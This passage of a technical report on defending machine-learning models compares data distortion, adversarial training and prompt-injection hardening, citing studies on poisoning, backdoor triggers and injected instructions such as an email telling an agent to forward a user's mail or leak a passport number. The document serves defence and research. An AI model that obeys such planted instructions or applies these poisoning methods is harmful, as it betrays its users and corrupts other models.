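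Poison can also survive a rewrite of the training data when nobody can identify what the poison is. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still tended to name that subject as their favourite.

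The team had another model paraphrase every answer before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the share of responses that named the subject from 64% to 44% for Catholicism, from 80% to 60% for Reagan, from 33% to 8% for Stalin and from 50% to 44% for the United Kingdom. The paper calls such reductions marginal, which understates the drop for Stalin. Still, paraphrasing did not reliably stop the attack, and in one test on a smaller model the share rose.

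A version of the attack in which hints of Reagan in the prompts triggered a preference for Catholicism also survived the defence. The defence rewrote only the answers, so rewriting the prompts as well might work better. These attacks also needed a lot of poisoned data, which made up the whole dataset in the main tests and half of it in the version with a trigger.

Distorting every sample in the same way leaves the trigger consistent. If the developer compresses all pictures at the same JPEG setting, for example, the model can learn the compressed version of the trigger. The attacker's original trigger may be similar enough to work, and if the finished product compresses its inputs in the same way, the trigger will match the learned version exactly. A language model that always rewrites a phrase the same way would also leave a pattern to learn.

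Random distortion helps only if it makes the trigger unrecognisable. Developers train models on rotated and blurred signs so that the models recognise signs in any condition. If a trigger is still recognisable after distortion, the model may likewise learn to respond to more versions of it.

Stronger distortion breaks more triggers but also removes more of the information the model needs. A model that reads X-rays, for example, may rely on details as small as a trigger. OWASP recommends keeping the original data and experimenting with the amount of distortion, but says these tests cannot be conclusive because a real attacker may use more sophisticated poisoning than the tester did.

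### How many documents distortion must ruin

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 or 500 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. Suppose that an attacker plants 500 to be safe. Distortion then has to ruin at least 400 of them, or 80%, to leave no more than 100. If the attacker plants $N$ documents, the share $r$ that distortion has to ruin is

$$N(1-r) \leq 100 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \geq 1 - \frac{100}{N}$$

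As with a filter, the attacker can respond by planting more documents. If they plant 2,500, distortion that ruins 80% leaves 500 intact. The developer would have to ruin 96% to stop the attack, or 99% if the attacker planted 10,000. Distortion can still be worthwhile, because planting many more documents takes more work and gives a filter more to find. Combining the two controls also removes more documents than either does alone. A filter that catches 60% of 500 documents leaves 200, and distortion that ruins half of those leaves 100.

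The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each document is either ruined or untouched. In practice, a damaged trigger may still teach the model something.
- Distortion ruins exactly the expected share. If it ruined each of the 500 documents with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the number of survivors would vary by about nine either way, and would be above 100 in nearly half of all cases.
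- The model sees each document once. If the developer trains on the data three times with fresh random distortion, a document has three chances to get through intact, and the chance that it does so at least once is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.
- The thresholds of 100 and 500, measured for a backdoor that produces gibberish, apply to the attack in question.
- Only the number of poisoned documents matters. Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack, where 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Against an attack of that kind, adding clean data would help.

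A developer should therefore treat 80% as an illustration of the scale of the task and not as a target.

### A separate training environment

Distortion protects the model only if nobody can add poison afterwards. If a developer rewrites a dataset, saves it on a shared drive and starts training a week later, anyone who can write to the drive during that week can insert a sample with an intact trigger. OWASP points out that if a developer cannot trust the engineering environment at all, distortion helps only against poison from outside it, such as samples from a supplier or users of a running product.

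OWASP recommends training the model in a trusted environment, separate from the rest of the engineering systems, and distorting the data there. It suggests separate storage areas for external data, application developers, the engineers who collect and clean data, training, and data collected from a product in use, each with its own access rights. The developer distorts samples after they move from the other areas into the training area. The distortion therefore also covers poison added during cleaning or storage, and fewer people can reach the data between distortion and training.

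Some methods leave less time than others between distorting the data and training on it. Training software usually crops or mixes pictures in memory just before the model trains on them, so there doesn't have to be a distorted file that someone could change. Rewriting text with a language model is slower, and developers normally save the results. The rewritten text should stay inside the training area, and checksums calculated immediately after rewriting can reveal later changes.

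Developers also have to protect the tools that distort the training data. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows that attackers can plant a backdoor through the distortion code, and urges developers to inspect any such code they get from outside. A rewriting model carries a similar risk because it writes every sample the new model will learn from. Draganov and colleagues found that instructing a model to love the United Kingdom was enough to make its harmless-looking answers pass on that preference to models trained on them. An attacker who could edit the rewriting model's instructions might be able to do the same, so the developer has to control access to those instructions as strictly as access to the data.

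## Training on adversarial examples to resist manipulated inputs

Filtering and distortion keep planted patterns out of the training data, but an evasion attack, such as the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign, needs no planted pattern. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the unfinished model, finds inputs that it gets wrong, and trains it on those inputs with the correct outputs. (OWASP also suggests this against poisoned data, which raises separate questions.)

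### The worst case within a limit

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

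Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. The attacker changes each input by adding $\delta_i$, chosen from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low despite it.

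For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. A common limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255, which people can hardly see. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed, but attacks outside it still might. For example, a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot, so training against changes of up to 8/255 gives no assurance about stickers.

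### An example with two features

Suppose that a model calculates the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ and accepts an input if the score is positive. It correctly accepts the input (0.5, 0.6), with a score of 0.4. An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.2. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the most damaging change lowers the first feature and raises the second. The input becomes (0.3, 0.8), the score falls to −0.2, and the model rejects it. For any input, the attacker can lower the score by 0.2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is $0.2 \times (2 + 1) = 0.6$.

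The developer now trains on (0.3, 0.8) with the label "accept". With the standard logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, and a step length of 1, the update is

$$(2, -1) + 0.55 \times (0.3, 0.8) \approx (2.165, -0.560)$$

The original input now scores 0.746. The weights have a combined size of 2.725, so the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.545, which leaves it positive at 0.201. One ordinary training step on the unchanged input would have left a worst-case score of 0.05.

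This protection can make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Suppose the model should reject (0.2, 0.6). Before the update, it scored this input −0.2 and rejected it. After the update, the score is about +0.1, so the model wrongly accepts it. The model would still have rejected it after the ordinary training step. No model could classify both inputs correctly under attack, because an attacker can change either one into (0.35, 0.6) within the limit. Robustness and accuracy conflict when inputs with different labels are this close together.

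### Projected gradient descent

In the example, one calculation finds the worst change. In a neural network, the most damaging direction shifts as the input changes, so Mądry and colleagues search in small steps with a method called projected gradient descent. For each training image, the developer does the following:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss.
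3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the parameters as in ordinary training, using the changed image and the correct label.

Steps 2 to 4 are, in one line,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

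where $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the gradient and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 8$. Each batch therefore needed seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, or about eight times the computation of ordinary training.

Nobody can prove that this search finds the worst change to an input for a large network, but experiments suggest that it comes close. The researchers started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

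Versions of this training that use less computation can fail. When the team used a single large step to make the adversarial examples, the network learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to the full search. Some small networks trained against the full search predicted the same class for every image, so the team made its CIFAR-10 network ten times wider.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

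Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a wide network that reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Adversarial training also reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training.

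A robust accuracy figure is only an upper limit, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. Many early figures were too high. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a re-test of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, found overestimates that often exceeded 10 percentage points. Researchers now compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 on the leaderboard at 8/255.

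In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on that leaderboard. In 2024, its makers reported a robust accuracy of about 74% and a clean accuracy of about 94%. Robust accuracy has improved greatly since 2017, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of images when an attacker makes changes that people can hardly see.

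Larger changes to the input reduce accuracy far more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a small network trained with projected gradient descent. The network's robust accuracy was 47.0% for changes of size 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

The same work also tested a one-step attack that takes less computation than the full search. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the one-step method scored 22.7% at 8/255, close to the full search's 23.8%. At 32/255 it scored zero, while the full search scored 4.1%.

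### Adversarial robust distillation

Small networks, which developers often need for phones or cameras, gain less from adversarial training than large ones do. In adversarial robust distillation, the developer first trains a large, robust teacher network. A small student network then receives adversarial versions of the training images and learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the unchanged originals. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label, for example that a picture is probably a cat but looks a little like a dog. OWASP describes the aim as smoothing the model's decision boundaries. Adversarial robust distillation differs from defensive distillation, in which the student never trains on adversarial examples.

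### Attacks on language models

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images, since an attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its purpose. Developers therefore often define the allowed changes by location, letting the attacker write anything in certain parts of the input.

Much of the recent work concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The set $\mathcal{S}$ then contains any text that the attacker could put in the email. The correct output is what the agent would have done without the planted instruction.

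This set is far too large to search thoroughly, and text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot nudge it slightly in the direction of a gradient. A developer can instead perturb the model's internal representations. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the developer can shift in small steps, just like pixels. This is faster than searching for words, but the shifted numbers may not correspond to any text that anyone could type. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried perturbing embeddings to defend against prompt injection and did not find it effective. That is one attempt against one kind of attack, so it does not rule the approach out.

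### Training on planted instructions

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, plant simple instructions in ordinary training data. Each of their 19,157 examples has a request from the user and some data to work on, such as "Given a dish name, provide a recipe" and "Omelette". The developer prepares them in three steps:

1. Insert the request from another example into the data, at the beginning or the end, so that the data might now also ask about the origins of yoga.
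2. Have the original model answer the user's request without the insertion. This is the preferred answer.
3. Have the original model answer the inserted request on its own. This is the rejected answer.

The developer then fine-tunes the model to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. A special message type marks the untrusted data, so the model can learn to ignore instructions in that data while following instructions elsewhere.

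The position of the insertion mattered a great deal. An earlier version, SecAlign, always put it at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in agent tasks was often the user's own request. The 70-billion-parameter model trained with this earlier recipe was secure largely because it did so little. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email, it completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model.

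With the new recipe, the same Llama model completed 84.5%. The gain over the undefended model seems specific to this model, and the researchers could not fully explain it. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. On a simpler test, where the planted instruction asked the model to print a certain word, it fell from 95.7% to 0.5%. No general test score fell by more than 2.7 percentage points.

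These fixed attacks were not tailored to the defence. When the researchers ran an adaptive attack on the simpler test, with full access to the model's parameters, it succeeded 47.1% of the time. They state that prompt injection remains unsolved.

### Training on attack prompts

Google DeepMind used stronger attacks to train Gemini 2.5, as described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025). The team wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and handles private information, then used automated attacks to produce many thousands of planted instructions that worked. For each one, the team generated a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack. It fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning.

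The team then used new adaptive attacks to try to make the model leak a passport number. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Type of attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, in natural language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, in natural language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
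| Beam Search, with random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Training almost eliminated attacks that rely on strings of random tokens, but one natural-language attack on the unfamiliar tool remained almost as effective. The two models also differ in other ways, so adversarial training may not explain the whole change. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to attack in natural language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. The training did not noticeably harm ordinary performance.

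### Searching for attacks during training

Both of these recipes prepare their attacks in advance. In the min-max formula, the attacker responds to the current parameters, so the attacks should change as the model improves. This takes a lot of computation for language models, and *SecPO* makes it practical by replacing the gradient steps with a search by other language models. In each round of the search for a training example, one model proposes eight planted instructions, the model in training responds to them, and another model scores how far it obeyed. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the developer trains on the most successful instruction.

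The team also changed the loss. Both *Meta-SecAlign* and *SecPO* use the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the planted instruction, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability from the original model, which serves as an anchor so that the new model doesn't lose its abilities. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the anchor holds, and $\sigma$ is the same rising function as in Kim and Lee's defence.

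*Meta-SecAlign* uses the injected input as $x_{\text{ref}}$, which ties the new model to the original model's behaviour under attack, the behaviour the developer wants to change. *SecPO* uses the clean input instead, so the new model is tied to the original's behaviour when there is no attack. This resembles robust distillation, with the original model as a teacher that receives only clean inputs.

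Three adaptive attacks that neither recipe had used in training succeeded on average 89.6% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with *Meta-SecAlign*, and 10.5% of the time against the same model trained with *SecPO*. Average scores on general tests stayed within a percentage point of the undefended model's.

Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours. The team saved the planted instructions from this run and used them to fine-tune a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 56 processor-hours with no further search. On AgentDojo, an adaptive attack with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against the undefended model, 78.8% with *Meta-SecAlign* and 8.8% with *SecPO*. The test used only 80 tasks, so these figures correspond to 65, 63 and 7 successful attacks.

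*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that is trained with rewards for successful attacks on a group of defending models, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack. Training the attacker used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main recent models.

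OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios that neither had trained on, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On harder sets of attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the attack, OpenAI reports one sixth as many failures as with GPT-5.5, released four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026). Wallace and colleagues nevertheless say robustness is far from solved.

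### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

Developers can train a model only on attacks they can produce, but real attackers can use others. Adversarial training is therefore useful only if it also makes the model resist attacks it was not trained on.

For images, adversarial training with a strong attack also protects against other attacks that stay within the perturbation limit used in training. The 2017 network scored 45.8% against projected gradient descent and 46.8% against an attack that used a different loss function. The protection fails outside that limit. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

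For language models, success against known attacks has been a poor guide to robustness against new ones. Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues replayed attacks they had designed for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which would have looked like a strong defence if they had stopped there. Attack success rates against Meta-SecAlign were also in single digits until researchers used adaptive attacks.

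The *SecPO* results are the best public evidence that robustness can carry over beyond the training data. The model resisted attacks it had not trained on and kept most of its resistance in agent tasks, which its training data did not include. But two of the three new attacks resemble the training attack because they also use a language model to repeatedly revise the planted text. The paper appeared in October 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to design attacks against the defense.

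The evidence on GPT-5.6 has a similar weakness. In the test where attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, the attacker was the same model that had supplied the training attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection from a 2025 competition, but people had written those attacks against older models, as in the misleading test of Gemini. OpenAI also ran a more informative test, in which it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The result suggests that some resistance carries over to harder attacks of the same kind.

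### Raising the attacker's cost

Shi and colleagues accept that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. They argue that a defence is still worth having if it makes attacks harder and more expensive, because some attackers will give up and others will need so many attempts that somebody notices. Defences could make attacks much more expensive than they are now, since the team built a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

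In their measurements, the evidence that attacks succeeded less often is stronger than the evidence that they required more queries. For the two natural-language attacks, the number of queries used to get the best result rose in one of the four comparisons between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 and fell in the other three. The argument about detection also applies only to hosted models, where the supplier can see the attempts. An attacker who downloads an open model can practise on a private copy as often as they like.

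Their stronger argument is that adversarial training works well with other controls. The calendar attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, but only 6.2% of the time when the team added a warning in the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. Most of that protection came from the warning, a runtime control, which had limited the same type of attack to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0. The warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

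Developers can also keep adding new attacks to training as they find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to discover weaknesses in its browser agent and patch them before criminals exploit them.

### Model makers and open weights

Customers of hosted models do not have access to the parameters, so only the developers, such as Google for Gemini and OpenAI for GPT-5.6, can apply adversarial training. Even with access, few other organisations could afford to train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red.

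An organisation that downloads an open model can fine-tune it against planted instructions itself. The *Meta-SecAlign* recipe took seven hours on eight H200 processors for a 70-billion-parameter model, and less than half an hour on eight H100s for an 8-billion-parameter one. Deployers can also download models that the *Meta-SecAlign* team has already defended, and adjust the strength of the defence without further training. The *SecPO* team has published its planted instructions, which spares others the most resource-intensive part of the work. Adversarial training therefore gives language models useful protection even when applied to a finished model, though none of these experiments compared it with training the same model adversarially from the start.

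The deployer's software still has to put untrusted text in the message type that the model was trained to distrust. If it pastes a stranger's email into the user's message, the model will treat any instruction in the email as the user's. The deployer should also repeat the adaptive tests after any later fine-tuning, since O'Brien and colleagues found that training on harmless text can accidentally remove a safeguard.

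## Whether adversarial training also protects against poisoned data

OWASP recommends adversarial training against some data poisoning as well as evasion, because it considers certain poisoning triggers to be "like adversarial samples". In its example, a self-driving car's training set contains slightly altered stop signs labelled as 35-mile-an-hour signs, so the model learns to misread any stop sign with a similar alteration.

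The argument has two premises:

1. Some poisons are small changes to training inputs.
2. Adversarial training makes a model ignore small changes.

If both hold, an adversarially trained model should not learn such a poison, even though the developer trains on each sample with its given label and doesn't know which labels are false. Suppose the developer trains against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. If the attacker alters a stop sign by less than that, the model has to give the altered sign and the ordinary one the same answer. Correctly labeled stop signs outnumber the planted ones, so that answer should be "stop".

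A yellow square changes the image by far more than the limit allows, so the developer trains the model to answer "35" for the marked sign and for every slight variation of it. This could make the backdoor more reliable. The argument therefore depends on how large the planted change is compared with the limit.

### Faint patterns that ruin accuracy

The argument applies best to what Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, call a delusive attack. The attacker changes the training pictures slightly but leaves the correct labels in place. In the simplest version, the attacker makes one faint random pattern for each class and adds it to every picture in that class. The network learns to recognise the patterns instead of the objects, then fails on ordinary pictures, which don't have the patterns.

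Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training limits this damage. Let $x$ be an original picture, $\hat{x}$ its poisoned version and $y$ the label they share. If the attacker changed the picture by at most $\varepsilon$, the original is one of the pictures within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned version, so for any model $f$ with loss $\ell$

$$\ell(f(x), y) \;\leq\; \max_{x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } \hat{x}} \ell(f(x'), y)$$

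Adversarial training minimises the loss on the right-hand side. If the developer makes that loss small on the poisoned pictures, the loss on the clean originals must be small too. The proof requires a correct label and a training limit at least as large as the attacker's.

The team tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for four of the seven training sets.

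| Training set | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each picture changed to resemble another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each picture changed to be easier to classify | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

When the attacker added one random pattern per class to the training data, ordinary training produced a model that did no better than guessing among the ten classes. The attacker needs no model to make these patterns, and generating them took about six seconds, compared with about five days for an earlier attack that did similar damage. Adversarial training on the poisoned data restored accuracy to almost the level it achieves on clean data, while adding random noise of the same size hardly helped against most attacks.

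The developer doesn't have to know the attacker's limit exactly. In a further test, Tao and colleagues measured changes by their combined size across the whole picture and varied the limit used in training. The best limits were between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. Larger limits reduced accuracy slightly, and limits that were too small didn't stop the attack.

These attacks altered every training picture, which a company that supplies the whole dataset could do but somebody who controls 0.01% of a web dataset could not. A filter would be useless against such a supplier, since removing all the poisoned pictures would leave nothing to train on. When only part of the data is poisoned, adding clean data also helps, as Tao and colleagues found with photographs of house numbers. However, clean data did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

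Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and the loss can be large. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that it reduced a standard ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.1% to 47.9%, and concludes that it does not effectively recover the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. Tao and colleagues are more enthusiastic about the defence, but their best-known version also left accuracy roughly eight to twelve points below the original 94.6%. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also found that larger training limits gradually disabled the poison but lowered accuracy.

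Developers often don't need to accept the drawbacks of adversarial training from the start. If they have a trusted test set, they can train normally, use it to check the model for sabotage, and retrain adversarially only if the score is suspiciously low.

### Poison designed for adversarial training

The guarantee depends on adversarial training making the worst-case loss small, which an attacker can try to prevent. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to do this. The data kept adversarial training from working even when the victim used a different network or training method from the attacker's.

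In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the view that poison can do little harm if the training limit is at least as large as the attacker's. Their attack creates "entangled features", which make pictures of different classes look alike to the network. Training the network to ignore small changes doesn't help, because the poisoned pictures have become less useful for telling the classes apart. This is consistent with the proof by Tao and colleagues, because the worst-case loss is still an upper bound on the loss on clean pictures, but it is now too high to be a useful one.

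Wen and colleagues also showed that one hybrid attack can poison both ordinary and adversarially trained models, so an attacker does not need to know which method the developer will use. OWASP cites this paper under its recommendation but does not mention the objection in the entry.

Attackers can also target a single input instead of overall accuracy, and ordinary testing would probably miss such an attack. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) designed imperceptible changes to a small fraction of the training data that control how an adversarially trained model classifies one chosen image.

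### Practising against poison during training

Ordinary adversarial training simulates an attacker who changes inputs to a finished model. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, simulate a poisoner instead. Their method changes how the developer handles each batch of training pictures:

1. Randomly choose about three-quarters of the pictures to poison. The rest serve as stand-ins for the pictures an attacker might want the model to get wrong.
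2. Give the stand-ins a false label, usually the most common label among the pictures to be poisoned.
3. Run a real poisoning attack for a few steps. It slightly changes the chosen pictures so that training on them would push the model towards the false label.
4. Restore the original labels of the stand-ins, and train the model on all the pictures in the batch, including the poisoned ones.

The developer needs only five steps of the attack, compared with the 250 a real attacker used, because the developer can attack the current model directly, while the attacker has to guess at it.

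The team tested this on image classifiers, mostly with 20 trials per attack. Where possible, the attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poison on a model trained with it. Gradient matching in the table is the attack from the Witches' Brew paper. "Last layer only" means the victim started from an existing model and retrained just its final layer.

| Attack | What the victim trained | No defence | Practice against the same attack | Practice against gradient matching |
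|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole model, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against one strong attack also protected the model against several others, which matters because the developer doesn't know which one a real attacker will use. The zero success rates are uncertain, because an attack that works 10% of the time would still fail in all of 20 trials about 12% of the time.

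In another test with only the last layer retrained, the defence cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 cut the success rate to 5%, but accuracy fell to 77.8%. This supports OWASP's suggestion for small changes, though a defence designed for poison loses less accuracy. Both defences took about five times as long as normal training.

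Spectral signatures and activation clustering beat both of them here, with no successful attacks and almost no loss of accuracy. But Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of poisoned pictures, and this attack places them close together, which makes them detectable by a filter.

### Visible patches

Geiping and colleagues also tried their approach on backdoors with a visible trigger. They put a 4×4-pixel patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. During training, the developer added other patches, chosen in different ways, to the pictures.

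| Patches added during training | Attack success, checkerboard | Attack success, logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Calculated to be as harmful as possible | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Cut from other training pictures | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Calculating the worst patch, the step closest to ordinary adversarial training, took about six hours instead of 17 minutes and gave almost no protection. Using patches cut from other pictures protected best and hardly reduced accuracy. This method is the same as CutMix, so the useful control against visible patches in this test was a form of data distortion.

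Ordinary adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to trigger patches planted in its training data. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They poisoned the data by putting a small trigger in the corner of 5% of the training pictures, all from one class and correctly labelled. They then measured how often the trigger made each network assign other pictures to that class.

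| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The adversarially trained networks also learned the trigger from less poisoned data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. Even with a single-pixel trigger, the success rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. A training method that proves the model's answer cannot change within the limit had a similar effect, raising the attack success rate on the digits from 36.3% to 92.4%.

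A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that pictures of cats contain three kinds of evidence for the label "cat":

- the cat's shape, with a strength of 1
- 100 faint details of texture, with a strength of 0.05 each, or 5 in total
- a planted trigger, with a strength of 1

An ordinary model can use all of the evidence, so the trigger supplies one-seventh of it, or 14%. If the developer trains against an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1, the attacker can turn every faint detail into evidence against "cat", and the model does better to ignore those details. The shape and the trigger each keep a strength of 0.9, so the trigger now supplies half of the usable evidence.

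Weng and colleagues give much the same explanation. They compared maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise. A trigger that always appears with the same class is another strong feature of this kind. In the conference's summary review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, the reviewer accepted that robust models pick up such triggers more readily, but doubted that "trade-off" was the best description.

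One of the team's triggers removed the blue from a few pixels. The researchers considered this a fragile feature, yet adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This is probably because removing blue can change a pixel value by far more than the 8/255 limit, even though people barely notice it. Whether a trigger survives adversarial training seems to depend on its size relative to that limit, rather than on whether a person would see it.

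Later studies have mostly agreed with Weng and colleagues. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five papers and summarises them as generally finding that models trained to resist certain adversarial attacks are more vulnerable to backdoors. The result depends on which attacks the developer trains against. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that training on adversarial examples that move parts of the picture, instead of changing pixel values, gave notable protection against common patch triggers. It also proposes combining different kinds of adversarial example.

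A developer who adopts adversarial training against evasion should therefore check the training data more carefully than before. Filters for poisoned data may also become less accurate. When Weng and colleagues ran the spectral signatures filter on ImageNet with 5% poison, every picture it removed was poisoned when the network had ordinary training, compared with about half when it had adversarial training. However, the poisoned pictures had false labels in the ordinary test and correct labels in the adversarial one, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. One method of repairing backdoored models after training did work better on the adversarially trained networks.

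### Phrases and meanings

The argument from small changes hardly applies to language models. A trigger such as "Current year: 2024" has no size to compare with a limit, and a trigger based on meaning, such as any question about Ronald Reagan, is an ordinary input. Adversarial training therefore helps against a backdoor only if some of the attacks used in training contain the trigger.

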